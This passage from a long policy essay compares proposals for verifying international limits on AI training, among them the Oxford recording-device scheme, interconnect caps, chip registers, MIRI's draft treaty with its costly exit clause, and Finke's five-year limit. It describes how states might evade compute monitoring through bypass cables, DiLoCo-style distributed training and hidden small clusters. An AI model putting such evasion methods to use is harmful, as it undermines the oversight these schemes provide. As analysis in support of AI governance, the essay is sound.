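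Each new publication would raise the floor. The essay's remedy, lowering the cap on chips, would fall on the states that hold the most. A state far below the cap would lose nothing and might even welcome the leak, since it would gain a better model while its rival had to give up hardware. The authority could also demand further irreversible steps that no party could have foreseen when it signed. A government that expects its rival to influence those decisions would have good reason to refuse to sign.

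The essay offers no equivalent of snapback. It mentions military action against dangerous violators but gives no details. The Security Council could threaten to restore sanctions it had already imposed on Iran. No such sanctions exist against the United States or China, and either could veto new ones. The nearest substitutes are the American chip controls and the Chinese curbs on minerals. If the two governments suspended these for 90 days at a time, and renewed the suspension only if each confirmed that the other was complying, either could restore its own penalty by doing nothing. A government could also abuse this power in an unrelated trade dispute, so the parties would need to limit the grounds for refusing to renew.

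## Verification that must be ready before AI limits can bind

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors of an AI agreement would have to establish where existing AI chips are, where each new chip goes, and whether the chips at known sites are doing only permitted work. Satellites, sales records and site visits can already help to locate chips. A limit on training depends on knowing what a rival's working data centre is computing, and no method can yet show this reliably.

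### How the Oxford scheme would check a computation

The main plan for verifying limits on AI comes from the University of Oxford. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence services use the same chips for secret work. A rival therefore has to learn whether a computation complied with the rules without seeing the computation.

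Suppose that state A has promised not to train large models and state B wants to check. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Engineers from both states inspect A's data centre and install recording devices on its network. They then monitor the equipment continuously, so that A can't add a cable that bypasses the devices.
2. While the chips work, each device turns the network traffic into *cryptographic commitments*, short strings of characters calculated from the data. B receives the strings and A keeps the data. B can't reconstruct the data from a string, and A can't later substitute other data, because that would produce a different string.
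3. A takes the original data, including its code and model weights, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there calculate the strings again. If they match B's copies, A has brought the true data.
4. The neutral computers test the data against the agreed rules. B may keep some of its tests secret, and it learns only the results.

The neutral data centre would need to re-run only a random sample of A's work. If forbidden training makes up 1% of the recorded computation and the neutral computers re-run 300 randomly chosen pieces, the chance of missing it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But re-running can't reveal work that the devices never recorded, so a hidden cable that bypasses them is a greater danger than a small sample.

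In a second version of the scheme, the AI chips themselves produce the commitments. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets an outsider confirm what program is running without seeing the data. This version would be quicker to introduce, but B would have to trust the chips, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The recording devices, by contrast, can use older technology, so the two states could manufacture them together. Harack and colleagues suggest that the states could run both versions at once, so a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

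They also rated how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Supplying AI chips to another state | Yes, on the same condition | The same |
| Pooling resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
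| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is closest to the first row. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November is closest to the last row. Harack and colleagues consider that row the hardest to verify because weapons move around and armies keep their workings secret.

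The recording devices might take only several months of concentrated work. New functions inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones. Harack and colleagues expect that serious preparation for a full system covering data centres would have to begin at least a year in advance, and perhaps a few years. All these periods start when governments commit to the work. Leading figures from the major AI developers were still asking the US government to support this work on 28 July 2026, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification devices.

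### What each method could support, and when

| When usable | Method | Limit it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Now, without the other side's consent | Satellite pictures, sales records and intelligence | A ceiling on very large training runs |
| Once the parties agree | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | A cap on chip numbers, or a complete shutdown |
| After months to a few years of work | Caps on network speed, and recording devices | A ban on training at sites that go on serving customers |
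| After several years | Tamper-resistant controls in most AI chips | Detailed rules, such as a safety test before training may continue |

Analysts who search satellite pictures for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A 1,000-chip site has chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. Electricity records don't reliably identify the smallest sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site.

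How much this matters depends on what a hidden site could do. The next table assumes each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed.

| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

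Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to prohibit training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could monitor compliance with the highest ceiling fairly well, because a site too small for them to recognise would need many years to exceed it. They would be almost useless for the lowest, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary building could exceed within a month. A cheat could also divide the work among several small sites or disguise a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

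Sales records can fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are much easier to follow because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If the parties registered every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

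Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the available methods for MIRI, an American group that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They found that most methods still needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none left. They could also confirm that a site was switched off, the fallback that Koopmanschap and Barten recommend when other checks leave doubt.

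Inspectors couldn't recognise forbidden work by looking at a chip. Enriched uranium shows what a centrifuge has been doing, but *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a computation leaves no physical trace. An agreement that relied only on inspectors could therefore shut a data centre or limit its size, but couldn't let it serve customers while forbidding it to train new models.

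A cap on network speed might make that distinction. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas groups that answer customers' questions can work separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two linked servers with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Writing text and generating images or video stayed below 1 megabyte per second, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed that figure as the cap.

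Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade the cap with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchange corrections only occasionally. This reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would take a little over a day to send under the cap. A frontier model would be much harder to train this way. If it had a trillion parameters and each exchange took two terabytes, one exchange would last 23 days. Loading the same model onto the servers for honest use would take just as long, so the parties would need an exception for loading, which a cheat could try to exploit. They concluded that the cap withstood basic attempts at evasion, but they regard better methods of distributed training as the main threat to it. Their prototype also took its readings from software on the operator's own servers, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept those readings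 as proof.

The recording devices in the Oxford scheme would give stronger evidence, and work on them has begun. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's value, though recording the much heavier traffic inside would probably have to be phased in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same processor. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

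Amodo is building a pilot that uses devices to record work and then re-runs that work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its results, including failures. These pilots are useful, but a rack is tiny compared with a site of 100,000 chips, and the companies have an interest in describing their field as promising. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers was more cautious, writing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more testing.

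Controls attached to the chips could eventually prevent violations as well as record them. In the design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour, a secure processor checks the instructions going to each AI chip and blocks forbidden ones. Any attempt to open the enclosure disables the chip. Several governments could jointly approve changes to the processor's rules. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Someone would still have to fit it to millions of chips, including any that their owners want to keep hidden.

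### When inspection helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject limits they would otherwise want because inspections that reveal enough to expose cheating may also help the other side to attack. When even the least revealing inspection that could prove compliance is too dangerous, no agreement is possible, although both states might have complied.

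Suppose that A has 20 data centres at secret locations. B needs access to at least 15 to be confident that A isn't training a forbidden model, but it could cripple A's AI industry by attacking any 12. Enough visits to reassure B would therefore also reveal enough locations for such an attack.

Harack and colleagues give two earlier examples of this problem. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and one of the main reasons is that effective checks would have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

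The danger is smaller when the other side already has the information. B's satellites have probably found A's largest data centres, so A loses little by admitting inspectors there. It has more to lose from revealing the small sites that satellites can't recognise, which are also the ones B most needs inspectors to find.

Narrow measurements can help too. Specialists working on the INF Treaty developed a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25 (Fujimoto and Benz 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The Oxford scheme is likewise meant to show only whether a computation was permitted. For especially sensitive users, Harack and colleagues suggest monitored data centres in containers that the owner could move to undisclosed locations.

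The neutral data centre would still be a very attractive target for espionage. A spy inside it might be able to read both countries' most valuable code, and neither country could undo the leak.

### Build the tools first or impose limits first

US Vice President JD Vance was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote this exchange and conclude that governments should invest in verification now, so that a credible agreement is possible when they want one. The instalment model supports this conclusion, since parties that discover cheating slowly must take very small steps or none. A limit that nobody can check would also put the more honest government at a disadvantage.

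Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, think it may be too early for arms control. They recommend starting with *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the American-Chinese incident channel as one of these measures.

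Others fear that AI will advance faster than the tools for verifying limits on it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that keeping AI under control requires time more than chips, energy or money. The MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would halt dangerous training and relies heavily on tracking chips to verify the halt.

Waiting could also make verification harder. Suppose that training a dangerous system now takes 100,000 chips and three months, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year. After three years, 3,700 chips would be enough, well below what satellites can reliably find. After five years, the period in the Oxford table, the number would be about 400, or four containers. The tools for checking known data centres might then be ready just when hidden ones were enough to train a dangerous system.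 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly excludes undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that most proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding the rest.

The case for waiting is strongest for limits that distinguish between permitted and forbidden computations, because these depend on tools that are still at the pilot stage. It is much weaker for a halt to building very large data centres, which satellites could largely monitor, or for an agreement to keep some chips switched off under inspection. But such crude limits also prevent useful work, since idle chips can't serve customers or do research.

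The parties could use this cost to speed up the technical work. For example, each could put a fifth of its chips into switched-off storage and agree that the chips can return to commercial use once the recording devices have passed a joint test. Both would lose money every month until the devices worked. If they postponed all limits until the test, a government that didn't want limits could delay the test. The inspections in North Korea slipped by years because they depended on the construction of reactors.

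A register of chips should come early in either sequence. It requires no new technology, each country can start its own, and every chip sold unregistered is one more that inspectors may have to find later. But China would probably demand a promise that the United States would not use China's register to enforce US export controls.

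## MIRI's draft treaty: six stages and a costly exit

A chip register is only one part of the agreement that MIRI has drafted for the United States and China. In 2024 MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could do so. Its fifteen articles would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The paper also describes six stages by which governments might reach such an agreement. A state could lawfully leave the agreement, but only after giving up its AI chips and advanced chip factories.

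### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data and use only approved methods. The run could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors both agreed in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. An agreement can't stop people from using those models, but it might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

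Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set a low ceiling on training computation instead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which they counted as near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation as the draft would allow.

Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Companies could keep larger clusters and continue running existing models on them, but they would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

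Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective, so the draft also restricts research. Scientists could not work on much more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, or on better AI chips, unless the agreement's technical body allowed it under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

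The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council would decide by consensus, so each member would have a veto.

States would register the largest clusters first. The table gives the schedule from an appendix to the draft, with the time each cluster would need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. These times are shorter than those calculated above for hidden sites because Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

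| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most clusters would thus come under monitoring at about the time they could finish their first forbidden run. However, Article V gives states only 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit, which conflicts with the two years in the last row. Negotiators would have to choose between the two schedules. A longer schedule gives inspectors time to find small clusters but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, also gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

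### The six stages

| Stage | What governments would do | Voluntary or verified | What it prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders renounce some uses of AI, including being the first to attack power grids or hospitals with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries start tracking chips and share limited data. | Voluntary | National chip records and early research on verification |
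| 2 | They open secure channels between senior officials, give notice of large training runs, and report each year on their most important AI systems and the locations of their data centres. | Voluntary and unverified | Standard reports that other states can adopt |
| 3 | They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. | Verification on trial | The technical rules of the agreement |
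| 4 | The agreement takes effect. | Binding and verified | Time for research |
| 5 | Researchers work on controlling superintelligence, and governments on unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. | Limits stay in force | The conditions for going ahead |
| 6 | The world builds superintelligence using what it has learned. | Coordination continues, without details | |

Scher and colleagues call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but in a later post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI referred to "our recommended rollout phases". The path lacks some of what makes an agreement staged. It has no deadlines and no test that the parties must pass before moving on, and a government that stalled in stage two would lose nothing.

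The steps are also very uneven. For three stages the two governments talk, report and experiment, and in the fourth they accept every limit in the draft. Because the first three stages demand little, Hua and Watson's model suggests that good conduct in them would not reveal much about how a government would behave in the fourth. The registration schedule makes the change slightly more gradual, but only for small clusters, because the largest come under inspection on the first day.

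The least reversible step, disclosing the locations of data centres, comes in stage two, before the parties have negotiated the limits. The parties to the INF Treaty also exchanged lists of sites early, but they had already agreed on what to destroy.

The United States and China have started on the first two stages. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles the secure channels of stage two. Their reported understanding on military decisions, if both hold it, would fit among the declarations of stage one.

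### How Article XV works

The agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same wording, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. The condition is weaker than it sounds because the withdrawing state alone decides whether such events have occurred.

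The notice period for withdrawal is 12 months, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under the INF Treaty. Under those treaties, a departing state only has to keep complying until its notice runs out. Article XV also requires a departing state to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. To that end, it must send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say they didn't readily find a requirement that went this far in earlier treaties.

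The duty to surrender equipment would affect much more than AI. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced, which includes the processors in phones and ordinary computers. A country with a large electronics industry would lose much of it by leaving, and the article offers no compensation.

Suppose that a state with a million H100s gives notice on 1 January. During the year it has to ship out or destroy its chip factories and chips worth about $31 billion at the draft's price. On the following 1 January it is legally free to train a model of any size. But its remaining clusters have at most 16 H100s each, and one that size would take almost 200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The state can't easily buy more chips, because the remaining members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country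 starting without either might need a decade or more to build its own.

It would still have its engineers and their knowledge. Article XV doesn't mention model weights either, although the duty to certify that the state can't deploy dangerous systems might cover weights too.

Other articles are meant to make a later withdrawal less dangerous. The Executive Council may cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no party can accumulate enough to develop advanced AI quickly after leaving. Even members would need the Council's consent to buy chipmaking equipment from each other, because Scher and colleagues feared that a country might join, build up a chip industry with the others' help, and then withdraw.

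A state that has left also remains subject to *Protective Actions*, the draft's term for measures against a superintelligence project, including sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies states should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A former member could therefore give others grounds for an attack by training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

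Article XV would be hardest on a state that wanted to leave because another party had cheated. The United States left the INF Treaty for this reason, and was then free to build the missiles it accused Russia of building. Under MIRI's draft, the victim of a violation would have to disarm before it could leave. In Lockwood and Thomas's models, the other side's ability to stop cooperating deters cheating, and Article XV takes most of that ability away. Scher and colleagues think both sides would lose a race to superintelligence, so they want the victim to respond with inspections, sanctions or force instead of racing.

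A government determined to race would have no reason to withdraw through Article XV. It could expel the inspectors and, with 100,000 H100s, complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in less than four months, well before a lawful withdrawal would take effect. Article XV therefore restrains only governments that choose to comply, unless someone can stop those that violate it.

### Kill switches, chip licences and data centres abroad

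Scher and colleagues suggest three additions that would make the agreement harder to leave or break, though they left them out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install *kill switches* in each other's clusters, which would let either government permanently shut off the other's chips. Manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip so that the chip worked only while several governments kept renewing its licence. Or the parties could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

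Kill switches would work against a government that simply broke the agreement, because it would risk losing its data centres. But the shutdown would be permanent, so a false alarm or a hacker who found the switch could destroy chips that banks and hospitals depended on. The threat would also be unequal, because the United States could probably replace its chips sooner than China could.

Mistakes are easier to undo with a licence, since the governments could renew it after a misunderstanding and the chips would work again. The protection it gives depends on how long it lasts. If licences ran for 30 days, a state that broke the agreement just after a renewal could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s before the chips stopped. With six-month licences, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with two months left. Short licences are safer in this respect, but they also give every licensing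 government a chance each month to demand something unrelated. Because only new chips would have the locks, existing chips would remain outside the system until they wore out, which takes a few years.

Data centres in third countries need no new technology, but they would give the host a great deal of power over the owner. The host would also have to resist pressure from both Washington and Beijing. Neither government would be likely to put its military computing there, and each would worry most about the military data centres the other kept at home.

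The draft mentions remote deactivation as one of the methods inspectors might use. This would be much weaker than a kill switch, because the Executive Council would have to order it by consensus. The United States and China could each veto the deactivation of their own chips.

### Whether a great power would sign, and who could hold it to the terms

The same veto protects the two leading members throughout the agreement. The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, and before it can find that a party has broken the rules. The draft does not require members to step aside in cases about their own conduct. A leading member that had given notice of withdrawal would stay on the Council for the full 12 months. Its rival could reject every foreign site it proposed for its chips, which would leave destruction as the only lawful choice. But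 if the departing member refused to destroy them, it could block any finding that it had broken the rules.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier version, is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Council had 15 members and approved inspections by majority vote. That would have made it easier to act against the United States or China, but probably harder to get either to join. The earlier version had no production cap or remote deactivation, but its Article XV was nearly identical.

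Enforcement against a great power would therefore fall to the other great power. Article XII allows a single party to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and the attacker can use its own veto in that review. Keeping the chips might not count as credible evidence alone, but a state that also expelled the inspectors would look very suspicious.

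Every party also promises not to retaliate against a justified and limited attack. The United States, for example, would be agreeing not to retaliate if China bombed an American data centre under the rules of Article XII. It is hard to imagine an American government keeping that promise, and a state that had already left would no longer be bound by it. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably force a small state to give up its chips. If either of those two refused, the other would have to choose between tolerating the refusal and risking a war between nuclear powers.

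In an online discussion, a reader asked what superpower would hand over power it could never take back. A member of the MIRI team replied that countries would negotiate the withdrawal terms extensively, that the team had no particular expertise in this area, and that he didn't have much confidence in the specific terms. He added that the agreement assumes leaders who are already very worried about superintelligence. Countries would then have to choose between joining, which gives them access to AI chips for existing models, and staying outside, where they would be denied chips or have their AI projects disrupted.

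This is a good answer for most countries, which depend on others for their chips. It doesn't work for the United States or China, because if either refuses to join, there is no coalition to exclude it and the present race continues. How much these two would give up by accepting Article XV depends on how dangerous they think that race is. A government convinced that superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens gives up little, since it never expects to want what the article takes away. It gives up a great deal if it puts the danger at a few per cent, or expects its successor to disagree.

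MIRI has not softened the terms since. Its *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the training limits, the threshold of 16 H100s and the 12 months' notice. It describes a shorter path to adoption, which it presents as one plausible route. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), published in conference proceedings that July, still acknowledged that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

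### The argument that delay is irreversible

In a footnote, If Anyone Builds It advises governments against starting with smaller steps that would let AI research continue but keep open the option of stopping it later. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why waiting could close off the option. If developers train a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, which requires far more intrusive inspection. There will also be more chips in more places. Finally, large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but states may build them once they see AI's military value.

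Algorithms also keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend has continued since August 2025, a training run at the draft's ceiling would by now produce a model roughly as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which the ceiling was meant to exclude.

This would get much worse if the first three stages took three years, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 27. To hold models to the same level, the parties would then have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could reach in 27 days. To make a forbidden run take two years again, they would have to monitor anything above 0.6 of an H100, the computing power of roughly two to six consumer PCs. Progress may also be less regular than this. The transformer,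 the design behind today's language models, is thought to have saved as much computation at once as about two years of progress.

Some of these changes are more permanent than others. Governments could collect chips that had spread, at some expense, but they couldn't make engineers forget a published method. Delay can therefore be as irreversible as any step in a treaty, even though no government ever decides on it.

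Scher and colleagues still recommend several small steps that governments could take immediately, such as tracking chips, setting up hotlines and refraining from building covert data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a research paper from May 2025, humanity should first develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which it calls an "off switch", and then probably use it. Such steps make a later halt easier, but MIRI opposes treating them as a substitute for the halt while training and research continue.

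The argument about delay also counts against MIRI's exit clause. Governments will take longer to accept an agreement they can leave only by dismantling their chip industries, and algorithms will improve while they negotiate. Milder withdrawal terms would give less protection against a state that left, but they might let the limits take effect while 16 H100s were still a meaningful threshold.

### How the halt would end

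Critics have complained that the draft has no exit plan, meaning a way for everyone to end the halt together. One critic, who favours slow, controlled AI development, argued in another online discussion that governments or companies could suddenly pull out of a halt lasting decades. In war games run by the critic's group, similar arrangements often broke down. The critic also thought that a ban on AI research would delay the safety discoveries that are supposed to end the halt, because safety research benefits from experiments on capable models and help from capable AI assistants.

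A defender of the draft replied that the governing body could relax the rules once developers had credible evidence that a system was safe, and that officials would by then know more than anyone drafting rules today. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the limits, including a safety field with years of proven success, but they leave the details open and didn't write the conditions into the articles.

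The voting rules make this omission more serious. The United States and China would both have to agree before the Council could raise the training ceiling permanently. A country that was behind when the halt began might prefer to keep it, even after researchers had solved the safety problem, because its rival's lead would matter again once the limits were lifted. It could block every proposal without breaking a rule. The other country could then accept the halt indefinitely, or withdraw under Article XV and lose the chips it wanted to use.

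## Finke's proposal: a five-year training limit with four months' notice

MIRI left open when its halt should end. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, took up that question in his 2026 paper. He proposes that governments limit training immediately and then spend five years working out when they can safely relax the limit. A member endangered by extraordinary events could leave sooner, on four months' notice.

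Finke assumes that China and the NATO members sign an agreement that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model. In his scenario, some states with smaller AI industries stay outside. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The 2026 talks between the United States and China have shown little sign of fear that strong.

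### Limits first, conditions later

During the five years, the members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. The members would then have to accept the conditions, because Finke expects some governments to fear AI more than others and doesn't want the organisation to impose terms that are too lax or too strict. The cap would rise in steps as developers met the conditions. If the members hadn't agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

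The idea of settling the hardest question later comes from the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. They weren't yet certain enough to commit to particular cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone, so they mainly promised to do research. Two years later they set binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, and no state has left either treaty.

Finke reverses this order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The world could tolerate two years of unrestricted emissions while scientists worked. MIRI's argument about delay rests on an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, two years of unrestricted AI research would cut the computation needed to a ninth of its starting level.

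The reversal also changes what happens if the talks fail. If the governments had failed to agree in Montreal, they would have been back where they started, with better research. Under Finke's plan, the limits would lapse after the members had already held back for five years. An extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. A veto would therefore end the limits, whereas in MIRI's draft it prolongs the halt. The members could avoid this by keeping the cap in place unless a majority voted to lift it, much as snapback under the Iran deal restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

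Finke recognises that developers who expect a limit to expire would use the waiting time to prepare. A cap on training runs doesn't stop companies from building data centres to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would double six more times in five years. Once the limit expired, a developer could start a run 64 times as large as any single site could have managed in the same time when the agreement began, even without better chips. Raising the cap in steps would avoid this jump, so the plan is much safer if the members agree on conditions.

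### Seven possible conditions

Finke looked for models in nine earlier treaties. Their clauses cover members that want to leave, but none defines when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. He therefore compares seven ways to define this, using four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition reflects whether the danger has passed, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is how easily everyone can tell whether developers or governments have met it. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves a government to change its mind, and *precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked before. His ratings are as follows.

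| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
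| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. By that ranking, progress in preparedness does best. Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. A council of experts could decide when progress was sufficient, but the agreement's members would have to agree on what to ask it. If they asked for the overall chance of a catastrophe, a government might not share the council's view of which dangers matter most.

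Narrower tests are easier to check but can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had relaxed a limit after the first trial would have relied on a result that a larger group of testers soon overturned.

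Raising the cap too early would be hard to correct. The members could lower it again, but models trained under the higher cap would still exist. Waiting too long would also do harm, but the members could still raise the cap the following year. This asymmetry supports Finke's decision to put accuracy first.

Some of his ratings are generous. He rates the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy, although he doubts that a good safety record with today's systems would show that stronger ones were safe. A government that wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. His rating of precedent for an agreement without any relaxation condition is low in the text but medium in the table.

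Scher and colleagues suggested the global project as one requirement for ending their halt. It would let governments balance development against safety in one place instead of leaving the choice to competing companies. However, if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke's recommendation combines three of the approaches: members specify the conditions later, they must decide by a fixed date, and they may withdraw early if extraordinary events occur. He thinks five years under the limit would also show how it affects safety research, which nobody can know when drafting the agreement.

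### Why four months

Finke bases the notice period on one scenario, in which a state outside the agreement, until then well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to exceed the limit by the time the data centre opens. According to Finke, the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, so he recommends four months' notice.

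The table shows what happens if the members give notice as soon as they discover the site.

| | Discovery on day one | Discovery after two months |
|---|---|---|
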